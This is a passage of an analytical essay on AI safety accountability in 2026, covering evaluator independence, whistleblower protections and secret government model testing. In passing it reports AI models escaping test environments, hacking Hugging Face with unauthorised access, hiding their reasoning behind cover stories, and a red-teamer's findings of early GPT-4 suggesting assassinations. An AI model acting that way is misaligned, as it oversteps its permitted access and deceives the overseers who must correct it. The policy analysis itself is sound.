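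METR says this affects its reports. In the Frontier Risk Report, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR might have made some of these choices without any pressure, since good editors also cut weak claims. That reason doesn't apply to avoiding comparisons, because a government deciding which developer's safeguards need attention would want to know which were weakest.

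Wijk and colleagues also worried during the Hugging Face investigation that if OpenAI suffered for having invited them, other developers might not invite anyone after a serious incident. They say this affected their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction. Their caution may have been in the public's interest, because one harsher report could mean fewer investigations later, but readers cannot tell which sentences it softened.

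Dependence does not always prevent criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections to a staff survey that Anthropic cited included the small sample and the wording of the questions. Anthropic still gave METR access to sensitive internal data that August, though one case cannot show how other developers would react.

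### The pledges and the private talks

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic also promised embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise about access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

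In private, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one of them. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

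The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce leaks but make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so exclusive arrangements could quickly leave few experienced evaluators for anyone else.

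Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood's summary on OpenAI's monitoring system, published later that month under terms from the summer, was an exception.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. The right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator might need help to avoid technical mistakes, but a right to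 comment would be enough for that.

These terms may matter for Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could require approval of Faculty's reports. When Anthropic announced the choice, it said it was still working out what embedded evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. METR's November report does not settle the question, since McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. Accenture also does business with Anthropic by promoting its tools to companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest, according to NPR. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

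In late September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a clause quoted by NPR, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord does not specify how these reviews should work, and Trump has called it only "morally binding". A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an evaluator whose report stays private.

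Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. These demands are closely connected, because control over a report does little to help an evaluator who never sees the important evidence or who expects to lose access after publishing it.

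### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which had tested its models before; Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff, for a team of six over four months |
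| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model from the run, plus training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and staff, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

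The assessors have different amounts of freedom within these limits. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, though OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

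Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will include the methods, conclusions and limitations, and any questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Withholding evidence can do more damage than redacting it, because Apollo can take redacted evidence into account when it forms a conclusion but may draw the wrong conclusion if it never sees the evidence. Apollo has the right to list the questions it could not assess, but this helps only if it knows what is missing.

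OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms protect against censorship, but it can be hard to tell whether a redaction is requested because the information is confidential or because it is unfavourable. For example, evidence that a secret training method makes models deceptive would be both.

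Apollo cannot publish information based on its discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the records and report any it found, subject to redaction. If it had no such records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

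The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and because an attestation makes OpenAI responsible for the statement. But if OpenAI refuses to attest, readers cannot tell whether it was hiding a failure or correcting a rumour. The employee also risks being identified, because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, and a request to confirm a detail might let managers guess who revealed it.

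Employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list have even less chance to speak privately. If one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

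A simpler but stricter limit bars Transluce from sharing results about internal-only models with the public. If it found a serious weakness in a model before launch, OpenAI could act on the finding, but Transluce could not tell the public while the model remained internal.

### Do the agreements meet OpenAI's promise?

Critics mostly compare the agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages could reveal concerns that no one thought to put in a formal document. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements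 as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects to OpenAI's power to approve team members in many cases and to set different terms for each assessor. Different tasks do call for different access. A team studying a model's internals, for example, may not need to interview managers. But if OpenAI decides separately what each assessor can see, their clean reports are hard to compare.

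OpenAI's description supports the critics' point about access. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An employee would normally have more freedom to follow an unexpected lead and ask a colleague about it. The company replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they could plausibly satisfy the accord, whose terms are much less demanding than what Altman promised. He considers all four projects worthwhile as a first step.

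OpenAI has come closer to keeping its word on publication. Apollo controls its conclusions, can disclose refusals and need not remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. METR had none of these rights when it tested GPT-4. Yet the agreements reveal little about how OpenAI uses the results when it decides whether to launch a model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions.

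## What weight do warnings from employees carry?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' risks but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Employees could share this information, but broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

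Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Former employees could also have a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage.

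The missing names did not weaken the letter much, because readers could check most of its argument against the agreements and the law. The signers made no claim about a particular model. An anonymous warning that a certain model is dangerous is much harder to assess.

The signers asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that employees should try this process, once it existed, before going public. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. A company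 hotline meets only part of the demand, since the signers also wanted outsiders to receive reports.

### Who knows the employee's name

What others can check depends on who knows the identity of the internal reporter:

- If only a journalist knows, the journalist can confirm the person's job, ask how they learned what they claim, look at documents and consult other sources. The company can answer the published claim. Readers have to trust the journalist's judgment of the source.
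- If nobody knows, including the company, the company can still compare the report with its own logs and test results. It can ask follow-up questions only if the channel carries replies. Nobody can judge the reporter's motives or expertise, or tell whether two reports came from the same person.
- If the employee speaks openly, anyone can look into their role, record and interests, and former colleagues can contradict them. But confidentiality duties may still prevent them from publishing the evidence.

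Staying anonymous in public does not always protect employees at work. Six Meta employees gave information on child safety to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing in September 2025, and four of them stayed anonymous. In July 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta to respond to an allegation that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with the Senate, according to EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

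A claim about a specific event is easier to check than an opinion, whoever makes it. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to Sam Altman, Microsoft first denied this, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny. The employee had alleged a specific test in one country without a required approval, which Microsoft could confirm or deny.

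Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some public facts support his concern. Both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Fortune (2026) noted. But whether the companies were being reckless is a judgment. Because Coxon gave his name, readers can see from his career that he was well placed to make that judgment, but this doesn't show that he was right.

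### A red-teamer goes to OpenAI's board

Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, gives a first-hand account of taking a safety concern to a board member. He released a podcast about it on 22 November 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, days after the board had removed Altman as chief executive. (Altman soon returned.)

Labenz was an outside tester, not an OpenAI employee. His company, an OpenAI customer, received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He asked to join the safety review and spent two months on the red team, working about 80 hours a week without pay. The early model tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

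Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4, because he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, but that the company was not on track to control stronger models. When he asked what conditions a model had to meet before release, staff would not tell him. He then spoke to a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside it. When the board member looked into the matter, OpenAI staff told her Labenz could not be trusted. She thanked him for the feedback, mentioned his "indiscretions" and said she would handle it internally from then on.

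If this is accurate, OpenAI's staff responded to a claim about the model by attacking the person who made it. Whether Labenz had broken OpenAI's rules had no bearing on how the model behaved. The board member did not need to trust him, because she was confident she could get access to GPT-4 and could have put the same questions to it herself.

Labenz is the only source for this story, including OpenAI's side of it. He is more credible because he includes details that count against his own alarm. He thought OpenAI had acted well in launching ChatGPT with a weaker model first, and he found ChatGPT's safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. He also admits that he kept quiet for a year partly because he did not want to damage his relationship with OpenAI.

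### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. It cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

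| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Unnamed sources | Unreleased models have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and helped prove hundreds of other results |
| These models are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests | Unnamed sources | Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, but the newest models' test results are not public |
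| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it | Unnamed sources, describing what researchers say | No transcripts or test results |
| Many employees think the strongest models cannot be safely released | Unnamed sources | More than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July calling for slower development |
| Executives may choose profit over safety | Unnamed researchers and employees | OpenAI announced in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns |

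Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they include people outside the companies, and readers cannot tell how many had tested the models themselves. If most of them heard about the same few tests from colleagues, having so many sources adds little evidence about the models. Their accounts are better evidence of opinion inside the companies, since people involved in a debate know what their colleagues are arguing about. The report therefore gives good reason to believe that many employees are worried, but weaker reason to believe that the models cannot be controlled.

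"Many" could still mean a small minority. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed the July letter were about 8–10% of the staff of frontier AI companies. Someone could also sign a call for slower development while thinking the current models were safe to release. Worried employees are probably also more willing than their colleagues to discuss safety with a reporter.

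The sources have interests both for and against giving such warnings. Employees who own shares could lose money if such a story alarms investors. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price in early trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though nobody has shown that the story caused the fall. But talk of models too powerful to release can also make a company's technology sound impressive.

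An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither denied that employees held these views, and neither offered test results to address them. Employees have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use, and Anthropic's spokesperson did identify a weakness in that remedy, since the models that hacked Hugging Face were internal.

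The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. Mills had reported what sources said employees believed, but IBTimes UK wrote that "AI staffers" had issued a warning. Representative Greg Casar then called for the public to hear directly from "these employees who are sounding the alarm". Even a closed hearing would be useful, because members of Congress could ask each employee which model they had tested and what it had done.

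A New York Times story from September, summarised by Lau and colleagues, relates more directly to release decisions than the later report. According to the story, OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents make these warnings more believable, but are not evidence of why executives dismissed them.

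### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, includes both sides' accounts.

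Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave it only verbally. OpenAI did not specify what Korbak had said or when. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and he invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

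OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned in their statements, but it did not say what the breach was or whether it had told the researchers about it.

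Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside safety organisations or that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether any of this broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same thing. Outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages to METR, the email logs and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases to judge either question, and OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. METR presumably has its own copies of what Korbak sent, but it declined to comment.

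Mowshowitz says that most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has also claimed that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Such a record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove what happened in October. Mowshowitz accepts that the known facts fit anything from retaliation to a breach so serious that OpenAI had no choice, and that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep its evidence private.

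The dismissals could affect outside evaluators whichever account is true. Evaluators working inside a company rely on its staff to tell them which records exist, what a strange log entry means and which tests nobody ran. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could be dismissed without explanation for working closely with outside safety groups. If she is right, staff will volunteer less, and evaluators may never learn what they left out. A report of no problems would then be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

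Companies need some limits on what staff can share, because a developer that expects its employees to ignore the agreed terms will probably give evaluators less access. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. They also urged it to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The next month, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors. One was METR, which Balesni had feared OpenAI would cut off, using the dismissals as an excuse.

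### Laws and reporting channels

No current law requires a developer to consider an employee's warning before releasing a model. Existing laws give some employees a place to report and some protection if they do.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to what the Right to Warn signers wanted. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporter monthly and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though a model could easily launch in between. These protections cover only employees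 whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might fall outside them.

The European Union's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People who use it can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, though someone employed in California might struggle to rely on it. The office can investigate a report, but the developer does not have to delay a launch during the investigation.

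The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, may also protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Act might protect an employee who reports that the company misled investors about a model's safety. It would not protect an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous.

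The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers the bill's most important feature to be that it covers such dangers even when no law has been broken. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

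The bill would also make retaliation easier to prove, and proof is often the main obstacle. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation law. The employee would have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

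Even so, the bill would not have covered much of the conduct described above. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act, but not talking to a journalist, as the Axios sources did, or to an outside evaluator such as METR. AIWI, a group that supports the bill, points out that it covers only employees and contractors. An unpaid volunteer like Labenz would probably have no protection. The bill would punish a company for retaliating against someone who gave a warning, but the company could still ignore the warning and launch the model.

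Grassley, who introduced the bill, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the House, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a broader draft in June that included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the pair's FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

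## Can secret government testing be trusted?

Outsiders could judge employees' warnings about unreleased models more easily if a government body tested those models and reported what it found. The US government tests some models before release but keeps the results and the rules of its current scheme secret.

### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

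The benchmarking process measures how good models are at hacking. It also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the order gives to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered and give the government early access to it. They can also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

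Under the order, the government can have early access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which may come before the public launch. News reports often describe this period instead as the month before the public launch.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) lead the work and consult White House officials and the Commerce Department. Some officials thought this gave a new group the job that CAISI, Commerce's testing body, was already doing, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

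The order calls only for benchmarks of hacking ability, so a model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon. It also gives developers no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA may never see the evidence it would need to challenge the agency's assessment.

### What has become public

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said the government would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework the next day with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller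 companies. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices carry out the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

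The text remains unpublished. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of the four agencies in the case that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

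For the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The claim that it contains classified information is surprising after the official's remark in August, though the document may include details from the classified benchmarks. The exemption for privileged communications suits drafts and legal advice better than a finished document that officials had already shown to companies. A court can judge these claims, but outsiders cannot, because the government's list describes the records without revealing their contents.

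CAISI's work has also become less visible. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI still published some evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause to fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and pointed out that it had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Budd, 2026).

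By November, CAISI was still not publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article's sources for the new arrangement are two unnamed former officials. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that the White House could mute or alter findings, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money. The halt in publication helps explain why the public knows CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards only from one sentence by Anthropic.

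### What outsiders cannot check

Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed because OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to disclose it. He called the process "productive", which does not show whether the government found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model in response.

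| What is hidden | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Whether officials exempted a dangerous model or singled out a harmless one |
| The criteria | Whether the tests could detect the danger, and whether every developer faces the same standard |
| The evaluators | Whether they have the necessary skills, and whether they have a stake in the outcome |
| The results | Whether the government's findings agree with the developer's own safety claims |
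| Who took part | Whether a model passed, failed or never had a review |
| The trusted partners | Whether early access went to the organisations that most needed it or to those with the best connections |
| The legal basis | Whether the agencies have the powers they are using |

Secrecy about which models the government has reviewed makes the other gaps worse. If a developer launches a model and nobody mentions a review, the government may have approved the model, objected to it or never seen it. Disclosing reviews matters more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because outsiders cannot assume that every important model was reviewed.

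Some of the gaps affect developers too. One source told Axios in September that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A company without a copy of the rules cannot easily show that officials departed from them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller companies that missed the August meeting know even less, and that some fear customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The framework excludes open models, which Nolan points out include the Chinese open-weight releases that most worry Washington.

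Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes another way secrecy harms safety research. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, independent evaluators and companies began working on ways to prevent a repeat. They cannot tell whether the government already tests for this kind of behaviour, so they may duplicate its work or miss the same problems.

### The case for secrecy

The details of a government hacking test, like those of developers' own tests, could help attackers. They might also reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. Even the results may show which defences a model can beat. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that there are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret.

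Secrecy can also keep a test accurate. If officials published their tasks, later models could be trained on the answers and score well from memory, as OpenAI suspected Astra had done on ExploitBench.

A column in Semafor offers a different defence, arguing that testing methods are too immature for the government to have much to hide ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"). It compares AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. The column concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and that the public would not accept secret tests for drugs or cars.

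The immaturity of a testing method is a weak reason for secrecy, because a new method is likely to contain mistakes that outside experts could find. A head start on repairs is a better reason. If the NSA learns that a model can break a certain kind of software, it can help repair the software before the model spreads, which benefits the public even if the NSA publishes nothing. The order's wording partly supports this reading, since it mentions strengthening critical infrastructure and does not promise the public a verdict.

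But a review that serves only as a head start gives the public no reason to think a model is safe. Officials and developers cannot reasonably keep the review secret as an intelligence exercise and then cite it as a reason to trust a release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came close to doing so when he spoke of approving Fable 5.

### Suspicion after a pass or a fail

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assumes that government testing is meant to build trust by giving a second opinion on a developer's claims. It argues that a secret process cannot do that. If a model passes, people may suspect that the developer has political friends or that the evaluators ignored a flaw. If officials block a model, as they did with Fable 5, people may suspect them of punishing the developer.

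Suspicion of political interference makes verdicts less informative even if the evaluators are honest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a competent review passes 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the probability of danger to about 3%, and a fail raises it to 82%. Now suppose readers suspect that half of all verdicts are political, and that these are equally likely to be a pass or a fail whether or not the model is dangerous. A pass then lowers the probability only to 9%, and a fail raises it only to 39%.

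The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, is more concerned about market power. It and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led a letter to President Trump from 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator.

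None of these critics gives an example of a review that officials decided for political reasons. But the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic before it restricted Fable 5, so the suspicion has some basis, and secrecy prevents officials from disproving it.

### Would publishing the definitions and criteria be enough?

Cato accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out an attack. It wants officials to use targeted restrictions for those details and publish relatively safe information, such as the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" and the evaluation criteria. In its letter, the coalition also accepts some withholding but calls for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be public.

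Definitions are the easiest part to publish. OpenAI publicly defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and the definition does not help anyone carry out an attack. The government could describe a covered model in similar terms and keep the exact threshold score secret. Publishing the score would be riskier, because a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what level of attack worries the NSA.

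Cato's request for the criteria is harder to assess because "criteria" could mean several things. The kinds of ability tested and the rules for judging success seem safe to publish in most cases, though there may be exceptions, such as a test that officials added because of secret intelligence about a planned attack. Publishing the exact tasks seems riskier because it could harm security and make the test results less accurate.

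Even with these exceptions, publishing this information would let smaller companies tell whether the rules applied to them and let experts point out dangers that the tests overlook. But it would not remove the suspicion of favouritism. If officials waived a published criterion for a favoured company, outsiders would not notice unless they also knew which models had been reviewed and with what result. Cato complains that the results are secret, but its examples of information that could safely be published include only definitions and criteria.

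Results are harder to publish because the order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Developers could also refuse to take part if a bad result might become public, and the government would then lose its early access. These are much weaker reasons to hide the definitions, which contain no developer's secrets. Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the rules for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

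The White House has already shown that a voluntary arrangement can be public. It published the accord that six AI companies signed in September, and in December it announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Publication may also make voluntary promises easier to enforce. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. Accusing a company of misleading consumers would be much harder if they had never seen the promise.

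### An unpublished American study and a published British one

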